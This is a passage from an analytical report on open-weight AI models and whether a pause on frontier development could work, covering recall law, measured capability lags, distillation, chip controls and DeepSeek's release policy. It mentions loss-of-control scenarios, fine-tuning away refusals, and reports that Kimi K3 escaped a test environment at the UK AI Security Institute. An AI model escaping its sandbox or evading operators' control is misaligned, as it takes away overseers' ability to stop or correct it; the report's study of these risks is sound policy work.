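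The same government moved faster against closed models. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report. The report adds that the restrictions increased demand for European AI outside the reach of American export controls, and that Mistral now markets itself on that independence. A model that Washington cannot switch off is a safer purchase for a European customer, but the same property takes away the government's control over it.

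The European Union has the most explicit legal power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, and remains in the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which includes the July 2026 amendments. Although the text uses the word "request", Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as a power to require action, with recall as the most extreme case. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a formal dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make those binding instead.

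The Act also applies to models that are given away. Its definition of making a model available, included in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers supply in the course of business whether or not anyone pays. The Commission could therefore tell Moonshot to stop offering Kimi K3 in Europe and to take down the model's files.

The legal recall does not cover downloaded copies because Article 93 is addressed to providers, who cannot reach them. A car maker can write to the owners of a faulty car, but Moonshot doesn't know who has its files. The definition also refers to supply on the European market, so it excludes a copy on a server in Singapore. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers stresses safeguards before release because misuse is hard to monitor afterward.

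A ban on use would stop ordinary companies and most of the public from using a published model, at least in the countries that adopted it. Determined people with their own hardware could still use it, as could everyone in countries that did not take part.

### Improving a published model

A ban on improving the model would achieve less, because people can improve a model cheaply and in private. In September 2024 Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in Epoch AI's data. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained it further on about 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 59.6%, and a revised version in February scored 63.6%. The researchers did not need Alibaba's help, and no safety test in September could have used their training examples, because the examples had not been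 written yet.

What people can get out of a model's weights changes for years after publication, so a commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an online essay from early 2025, would judge a model more by measures such as its training compute than by what it can do on the day of release. The commenter is right about where the risk lies, but regulators who followed this approach would also restrict many models that never turn out to be dangerous.

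People can also improve a model without changing its weights, by connecting it to a web browser or laboratory software, or by letting it work on a problem for longer. Running it more cheaply has a similar effect, because the same money buys more work. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, vLLM and its partner Inferact released a small companion model that guesses several words ahead, so the large model only has to check the guesses. For a single user on 16 high-end chips, this raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second. An independent programmer rewrote part of Moonshot's code to run faster on older chips, and within a day the vLLM team had added the improvement to its own version.

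Some improvements still need a great deal of hardware. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before publishing it in October 2026, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. An outsider would need a large cluster to train a model of that size for weeks, and a government that tracked chips might notice. Chip controls could therefore slow the improvements that need the most computing power, but not small fine-tuning jobs or new software. Barnett and colleagues list models that nobody can fine-tune to be dangerous in new ways as one possible answer, but rate the technology's readiness as low.

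### Using a published model for AI research

AI research takes ideas, programming and experiments. A published model can supply some of the ideas and programming to anyone who can run it. Experiments with large models need many chips, so a government that controls the chips keeps some control over the research.

How much control a halt on AI research keeps after a model is published depends on what the model can do. If the model can only fix bugs and summarise papers, it contributes little to research, and failing to cover it weakens the halt only slightly. If it can run whole projects, someone could use many copies to look for more efficient ways of training. Any success would reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability, and a training pause that relies on limiting chips would slowly stop working. For people who want to halt training for years, this may be the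 most serious consequence of publication.

Mozilla estimates that open-weight and closed models can both do tasks that would take a skilled person up to eight hours, and that open models reach tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed ones. The estimate is based on data from METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete, mostly in software. Research also requires choosing a good question and recognising a misleading result, so a model that passes these tests might still be a poor researcher.

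While a model's weights are closed, its developer can train it to refuse research on better training methods and can watch for customers who get around the refusal. Barnett and colleagues list this refusal among the tools that are ready to use. Once the weights are published, anyone can train the refusal away, and the remaining tools on their list target people. Governments could track leading researchers, outlaw certain lines of work and monitor researchers' computers. These measures are technically easier than redesigning chips but much more intrusive. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand governments' authority.

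### Whether any response would work

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* takes the most pessimistic view. It uses "loss of control" to mean an AI system acting on its own in ways that its operators cannot stop. Many researchers told the author that closed developers would see such behaviour first and that the world would then have time to restrict open models. The essay replies that closed developers might keep quiet about what they saw, and that experts have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning. It also argues that one developer that kept publishing its models would undo the restraint of all the others, and that a ban would have to cover every major power within the months that open models take to catch up.

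Even a worldwide ban would have to deal with copies and leaks. The essay compares them to pirated films, which are still easy to find after decades of enforcement, and to images of child abuse, which are still widely available despite severe penalties. It concludes that an effective ban would need extreme surveillance and harsh punishments for possession. The author does not want this and generally supports open models, but sees no workable plan.

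MacCarthy also uses the example of child abuse images but reaches the opposite conclusion, since nobody thinks laws against such images are pointless just because some people break them. The two writers judge a ban by different standards. MacCarthy wants far fewer people to use dangerous models, and a ban could probably achieve that. The essay is about disasters that a single user could cause, and a ban that stops 99% of users may fail to prevent those.

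The best reply to the essay comes from a commenter who draws on a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks and others. The commenter argues that published weights give weaker groups a powerful model but not the chips to run it on a large scale. Somebody with one server can run a few copies, while a company with a data centre can run many thousands. A government that controls data centres can therefore still prevent harms that require a lot of AI labour, such as a large automated research effort.

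Another commenter answers that some harms need hardly any computing. It would cost very little to generate instructions for a dangerous weapon and some help when the laboratory work goes wrong. Recent evidence from computer security supports this. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used published security fixes for Firefox to work out how to attack people who had not yet received them. It produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. No plausible limit on chips would prevent someone from buying that much computing.

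After a model's weights are published, a pause could still limit harms that need thousands of chips, but little would stop those that need only a few. As chips and software improve, the same harm will take fewer chips. Barnett and colleagues expect control to require more invasive measures once dangerous models are in use, and warn that control may then be impossible.

Another researcher's reply in the same discussion applies even if nobody is stopped. It argues that the world is better off if the most powerful developers keep their own models under control, because those models can help defend against uncontrolled ones. This defense works best when the controlled models are stronger. If an open-weight developer took the lead, defenders would have no model better than the ones attackers could download.

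## How far open-weight models are behind

The third step of the replaceability argument depends on how close open-weight developers are to the frontier. Several organisations have measured the lag, and their figures for 2026 range from about four months to about nine. Much of that spread arises because they use different tests and define catching up differently.

### Lag and capability gap

Researchers measure how far open-weight models are behind either in time or in score. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a level of capability to when an open-weight model does. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date.

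Epoch AI publishes scores that can be used to work out both. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number, on a scale that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the model scored 157.3. The best closed model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.5, so the capability gap was

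162.5 − 157.3 = 5.2 points.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was the first closed model to score at least 157.3, on 5 March. GPT-5.3 Codex, also from OpenAI, had fallen just short in February, with 156.2. The lag from 5 March to 16 July was 133 days, or about 4.4 months. Moonshot had said it would publish the weights at the end of July, so counting to that date would add about two weeks.

One day earlier, both figures would have been far larger. The best open-weight model was then GLM-5.2, which scored 152.0 and trailed Claude Fable 5 by 10.5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed GLM-5.2's score in November 2025, almost eight months before. A single release halved the gap and cut the lag by more than three months. The choice of day can make open-weight models look close or distant, so averages over several months are more useful.

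### Epoch AI's averages

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to "around 3", with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag is the time open-weight models took to match the best score of any model. The capability gap, which is the difference between the best score of any model and the best open-weight score at a given time, averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times there was no gap. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

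Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch describes this as a slightly larger gap than before, but the new lag is well inside the old interval and the method had changed. The two averages are therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers were falling further behind.

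The "not significantly better" criterion has a large effect on the estimated lag. Every score on the index is an estimate, so Epoch redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open-weight model as caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can pass. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

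### How long an 8-point gap takes to close

The four-month lag looks too short for an 8-point gap. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier Epoch estimate was about 15. At those rates, 8 points take

8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months, or 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months.

Epoch finds the lag by looking back to when closed models had the score that the best open-weight model has now. The division estimates how long open-weight models will need to reach today's best closed score if they improve as fast as the frontier has. The two figures can differ when the pace changes. If open-weight developers slowed down, for example, they would need longer than the lag to reach that score.

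At a steady pace, however, measuring in either direction gives the same answer, which is the gap divided by the rate. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's generous test for catching up. Under the strict test the lag is six months, and the remaining difference of a few weeks is within the uncertainty. At these rates, a gap of 7 to 11 points would take 5.6 to 9.4 months to close.

If this index is a fair measure, a model as good as today's best should therefore be available to download in six or seven months, rather than four. Open-weight developers would still be behind then, because closed developers would have gained about another 8 points.

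### Hacking

An average over many subjects may be a poor guide to the abilities that would make somebody want a pause. Hacking is the best-measured dangerous ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the first estimate from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

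The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

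The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a model must complete 32 steps on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier for hacking even when it was released. The "4 to 7 months" therefore applies only to the best open-weight model, and the runner-up was further behind on long attacks. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of these simulations, and they contain no active defenders.

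Epoch AI found a similar lag in October 2026. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch used the hacking version of its index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. AISI and Epoch used different tests on different models, so Epoch's higher figure doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer.

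### An American test of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the same Z.ai model more broadly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI and the British testers both found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older.

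CAISI's scores by test, in per cent, vary much more than the overall comparison suggests:

| Test | Are the questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
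| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

On mathematics and science tests, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with closed models released only weeks before it. Those tests can no longer distinguish between strong models, because every model gets almost everything right. On the harder tests, GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2.

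### The nine-month estimate

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months to nine months if American companies succeed in stopping rivals from learning from their models' outputs. The article gives no method or data for the nine-month figure, so it is an informed guess. It also presents Epoch's finding of 6 to 7 months as a difference in general intelligence, although Epoch measured only hacking.

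The scores the article quotes are firmer. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points, and the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. This 18-point gap can't be compared directly with Epoch's 8-point gap because the two indexes use different scales. Converting it into months would require knowing how fast the frontier rises on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up, so part of any apparent decline since the summer may come from the new tests. The article is probably right that the gap had grown, because Anthropic had released a stronger model and open-weight developers had not matched it, but it is much less clear by how much.

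### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively. It notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't study, so its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. But the model did significantly worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published. One private test isn't conclusive, since it may measure a skill that Z.ai neglected. Still, a company's own comparison should count for little when an independent one is available.

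In an older case, open-weight models also appeared further behind on unusual problems. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-R1 overtook OpenAI's o1-preview in January 2025, only four months after o1-preview came out. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, tested models on 19 deliberately unusual machine-learning problems and found that open-weight models still had not caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. Unusual problems are harder to prepare for, so they may better show how a model handles work its developer did not anticipate.

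Closed developers also have models that the averages leave out. Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not available to the general public. It scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Open-weight models must be further behind closed developers' internal models than behind the ones they sell, though outsiders can't say by how much.

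### Why it may be shorter

Some testing errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. Many testers use the models through hosting companies, which can lower a model's scores by setting it up badly or compressing its weights too far. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. When CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, the scores fell by 5 to 10%, more than the difference between most leading models on those tests.

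AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't try to elicit their best performance. A motivated user might spend weeks doing so.

A lag measured in months doesn't account for price, which also matters. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds at a step only occasionally, but not when it cannot do the step at all.

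People who use the models for work also seem to find them better than models built only to score well on benchmarks. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple.

### Differences between fields

Open-weight models are further behind in some fields than in others, and how much a pause would likely lose depends on which field people are worried about. In September 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a test of spatial understanding. The result suggests that the lag outside text and code can be longer than Epoch's general average.

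Interconnects considers the Artificial Analysis index a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier, and doubts that open-weight models were ever as close overall as the index suggested. But Interconnects expects them to stay close behind in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. The results of CAISI's private programming test fit poorly with that expectation, possibly because open-weight models keep up on short, checkable problems but fall behind on large programs, where an early mistake can ruin work done days later.

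None of these measurements shows how far open-weight models are behind on biological weapons, the field that many governments worry about most. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more willing to answer sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A government would therefore be guessing if it used the general average to estimate how long it had to prepare for a biological threat.

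### What keeps open-weight developers behind

The main cause is a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. A company with less computing power has to train smaller models. It also does research more slowly, because most of the computing at AI companies goes into experiments and it can run fewer of them.

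The shortage has set open-weight developers back less than a tenfold difference might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 10^25 calculations to train. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25. DeepSeek's model scored within a point of GPT-5 on the index, eight and a half months later, with roughly a seventh of the computing. Later developers evidently need much less computing to reach a similar level, partly because training methods have improved for everyone and partly because following someone has advantages.

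#### Copying methods

One advantage followers have is knowing what works. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides the history of language models into three eras, in which developers made models bigger, then taught them to reason, and then taught them to carry out long tasks. In each era, a leading company made a breakthrough, and its rivals worked out how and caught up. On this account, the lag should be longest just after a breakthrough. Epoch's figures fit this pattern. They show no gap in the summer of 2024, before OpenAI released its reasoning models that September and DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later.

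In another example from Epoch AI, a small academic team had limited public information but came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

Copying can shorten the lag but is unlikely to remove it. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept developing its own models. The leaders can copy as well, and companies that publish their weights and explain their methods are the easiest to copy.

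#### Distillation

A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation, but it does not name them or describe their evidence. Both sides have commercial reasons for their claims, since accusations of copying can help a company win tighter restrictions on its rivals and denials can help a company attract investors.

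How much distillation helps matters more for the lag. Epoch AI examined several small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own R1. One, with 32 billion weights, scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1. Epoch roughly estimated that reaching that level by ordinary training would have taken "multiple orders of magnitude" more computing, meaning hundreds or thousands of times as much. On science questions the saving was only several-fold, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1.

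Epoch doesn't trust the striking mathematics result as a guide to general ability, because a model can learn to do well on one kind of problem and remain weak on others. It looked for broader evidence and found little. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat similar models on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, but other improvements also contributed. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation might reduce the computing needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

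The amount of data does not seem to be an obstacle. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distillation works less well for teaching a model to do long tasks, which usually requires having the model attempt such tasks and learn from its mistakes. A developer still has to build the software for this training and pay for the computing.

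Z.ai's recent models show how much a developer can gain without training a new model from scratch. According to Z.ai, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. Developers can use distillation in post-training, but that isn't evidence that Z.ai did, and Epoch doesn't list Z.ai among the companies that Anthropic accused.

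#### Chip controls

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Many of these companies have rented them from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and in the autumn of 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed releases because it had less access to chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's much slower chips. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do about 2 quadrillion calculations a second at low precision, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, depending on the task, according to Tom's Hardware.

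Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, at about the time the rental rules changed. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which cause mattered most.

In April 2026, Epoch AI thought Chinese developers were unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years. It was less sure about the longer run, when China may produce better chips of its own. It added that the lag could grow even if the difference in computing power stayed the same, because leading companies can use more copies of better models to speed up their research.

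However, chip controls affect only some open-weight developers. Amazon and Nvidia can get all the advanced chips they are willing to pay for. American open-weight models were not ahead of Chinese ones in mid-2026 (Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143 on Epoch's index in June, nine points below GLM-5.2), but lack of access to chips doesn't explain that. The lag depends on which companies publish their models' weights as well as on how good the models are. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the lag would disappear without any technical progress.

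### The likely successor

In mid-July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was less than one point behind. If Anthropic had stopped that month, OpenAI would have led the next day.

Only two closed companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had models that scored above Kimi K3's 157.3. The best models from Google, Meta and xAI scored between 153.9 and 154.6, though the margins of error overlap. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped, Moonshot would have had a reasonable claim to the lead. By November, at least four companies would have had to stop, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all stood between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware. The two indexes measure different things, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

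Step 3 is therefore weak if only one company pauses, but much stronger if all the leading American companies do, for instance under an American law that did not bind China. An open-weight developer would then need perhaps six to nine months to pass the point where those companies stopped, if it could keep up its pace without a leader to learn from.

The lag also matters if nobody pauses. If it stays between four and nine months, people will be able to download a model as good as the best public model of November 2026 between March and August 2027, provided that somebody still publishes models at that level. AISI treats such an interval as time for defenders to prepare. It warns that it cannot predict from its measurements whether open-weight developers will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so dates estimated from past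 averages are least reliable for the most worrying models.

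## Whether a developer that took the lead would still publish

The companies that publish their weights today started doing so while they were behind. Step 4 of the replaceability argument depends on one of them continuing to publish after it takes the lead. That is doubtful, because many of the commercial reasons for publishing apply mainly to a company that is trying to catch up.

### Why followers publish

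A company with the second-best model has to give customers a reason not to buy the best one. Publishing the weights helps because customers can then adapt the model, keep their data on their own machines and choose among hosting companies that compete on price. They also don't have to worry that the developer will withdraw the model after they have built a product on it.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes what Chinese developers have gained by publishing their models' weights. Companies around the world now use Chinese models in their daily work, and those that build on Qwen may go on to buy cloud services from Alibaba. Other start-ups saw from the attention DeepSeek received in January 2025 that publishing a model could help them attract investors and staff. A developer with few chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model,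 so it also benefits when customers run its published model elsewhere.

*DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (武, 2025), by a software researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes DeepSeek's approach in similar terms. According to the paper, the company used better software to make up for weaker hardware, gave its models away so that they would spread, and prioritized building a community of users and products.

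DeepSeek gives a less commercial reason for publishing. It calls itself a research team exploring artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work, and says it wants to make the technology available to everyone. If the company means this, it should be more likely to keep publishing after taking the lead than if it published mainly for marketing.

### What a leader would give up

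A leader can charge a high price because nobody else sells anything as good. Suppose the leader spends $2 on computing to answer a batch of requests and charges $10. The other $8 goes towards training, salaries and profit. If the leader publishes the weights, a hosting company that paid nothing for the training can offer the same model for $3. A follower gives up less by publishing, because similar models already keep its price down.

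The other benefits of publishing shrink too. A leader attracts investors and staff by being the best, and customers will try its model without being offered the weights. Rivals would also learn more from a leader's published model than from a follower's, because they could study and build on something better than their own. A leader short of chips would still have trouble serving everyone, but it could license the weights to a few large hosting companies and keep the right to withdraw them.

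All of the companies that led the frontier in 2026 kept their best models closed. This is fairly good evidence about what leaders do, but it may partly reflect which companies become leaders, since revenue from closed models pays for the computing needed to stay ahead. The evidence may therefore apply less to a developer that took the lead because others had paused.

A developer that took the lead might also badly need money. Stanford HAI found in December 2025 that Chinese developers were trying several ways to make money from the popularity of their open-weight models, and that nobody knew whether these would work in the long run. Moonshot's licence, which requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement, is one such attempt.

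Companies that make most of their money from something other than AI models have less to lose by publishing them. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so both profit when people run more AI, whoever trained it. A free frontier model might bring them more business than it cost to train. They are therefore more likely than a start-up to publish if they took the lead, although neither was close to it in 2026. But Meta and Alibaba also have large businesses outside AI models, and they decided to keep their flagship models closed.

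### What developers have done

Meta published a frontier model, Llama 3.1-405B, in the summer of 2024. This shows that a large company will sometimes publish a model as good as any in the world, at least when it thinks the danger is small.

Meta still sees value in open weights, but it no longer publishes those of its best models. It kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and in August published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model. At the same time, according to the Hindustan Times's *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called for the United States to lower its barriers to open models.

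Alibaba now does much the same. It kept Qwen4-Max closed, then published Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Meta and Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models though neither had taken the lead, so a developer can become unwilling to publish well before step 4. Their motives are less clear. Alibaba says it had already removed data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills, which should have made the model safer to publish. It still withheld the weights, which suggests that money was at least part of the reason.

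The start-ups have kept publishing their best models, but with more precautions. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. The delay gave those organisations time to make repairs, but the model could still do harm, since Epoch AI later used it to build working attacks on Firefox.

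Other developers have tried to make the model itself less useful for attacks. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That month Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would soon be able to do real harm, first through hacking and then through biology. He had some evidence for the claim about hacking. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, although it did not go on to attack anyone else's website.

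Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material from the training data balanced cost and effectiveness well but was imperfect. His caveat fits the experiments on filtering, in which further training restored the missing knowledge.

A developer that took the lead could publish a weakened version of its best model and keep the full version for its own service. The developer would still control the full version, but nobody could recall the weakened one.

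The start-ups' record is the most relevant to the argument because Moonshot was the strongest candidate for the open-weight successor in mid-2026. The start-ups still publish their flagship models, but these trail the frontier by several months. No Chinese start-up has yet had to decide whether to publish a model that leads the field.

### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted on its website a summary of its policy on "systemic risk" (harm on a very large scale). According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, this was the first time the company had written down when it would not publish a model's weights, and the document was gone from the website by the next day. DeepSeek may have been revising it or may have had second thoughts, so it is unclear whether the policy is in force. The document's contents are known from press reports and from copies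 that users saved.

The fullest account comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The 12-page document covers four risks: large-scale hacking; help with chemical or biological weapons; harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people or a few powerful decision-makers; and loss of control, in which people can no longer steer, change or shut down a model.

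For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the models at the global frontier. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | How the model compares on a given risk | What DeepSeek must do before publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Carry out a "red-line analysis", apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee |
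| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis that shows a documented margin of safety, and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek rates each risk separately rather than using an overall ranking for the model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). For example, a model could be rated L1 for manipulation and L3 for hacking. The L3 rating alone would then block publication unless DeepSeek could document the margin.

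#### Testing without outside safeguards

DeepSeek evaluates publishing a model separately from hosting it. In each case, it asks whether the model can do something harmful, whether it tends to do so, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger enough. For a model hosted on its own website, those safeguards can include filters that check requests and answers, but DeepSeek has to test any model it plans to publish without them. The same model could therefore pass the evaluation for hosting and fail the one for publication.

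This is close to the advice Tse and colleagues gave open-weight developers. At L2, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that still work after publication. The requirement is sensible, but few such safeguards exist.

#### The red lines

Unlike the tiers, which only compare a model with other models, a red-line analysis tests whether the model is too dangerous regardless of what else is available. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework sets five red lines across the four risks, and each depends on where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it and what it would enable them to do.

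DeepSeek then estimates how likely and severe each harm is, and records how uncertain the estimate is. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can suspend the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The strictest tier, L3, covers almost exactly the situation in step 4. If the American companies paused and DeepSeek's next model overtook theirs at hacking, that model would by definition be in L3 for hacking, and DeepSeek could no longer publish it routinely.

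DeepSeek might still publish such a model. A model can be the best in the world at biology and still be far from able to help anyone build a weapon, and the company could document that margin and release it. The policy is better evidence that DeepSeek would hesitate than that it would refuse. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the policy applies only to models DeepSeek has not yet released, so it cannot help with weights that are already public.

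### DeepSeek rates its own models

DeepSeek decides which tier a model belongs in, carries out the red-line analysis and judges whether the margin is large enough. It keeps the record of the margin internally, but promises to publish with each model a document summarising the test results and explaining the decision to release, which would give outsiders something to criticise.

According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but is not required to. Some of the people who approve a release would therefore come from the teams that built the model and want it used. 刘 doubts that a company will keep its self-imposed promises when they conflict with its commercial interests.

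DeepSeek could get a convenient rating without lying. Test scores depend on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities, and even the instructions they give it can matter, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. A score difference of a few per cent could move a borderline model from L3 to L2. So could the choice of tests and comparison models.

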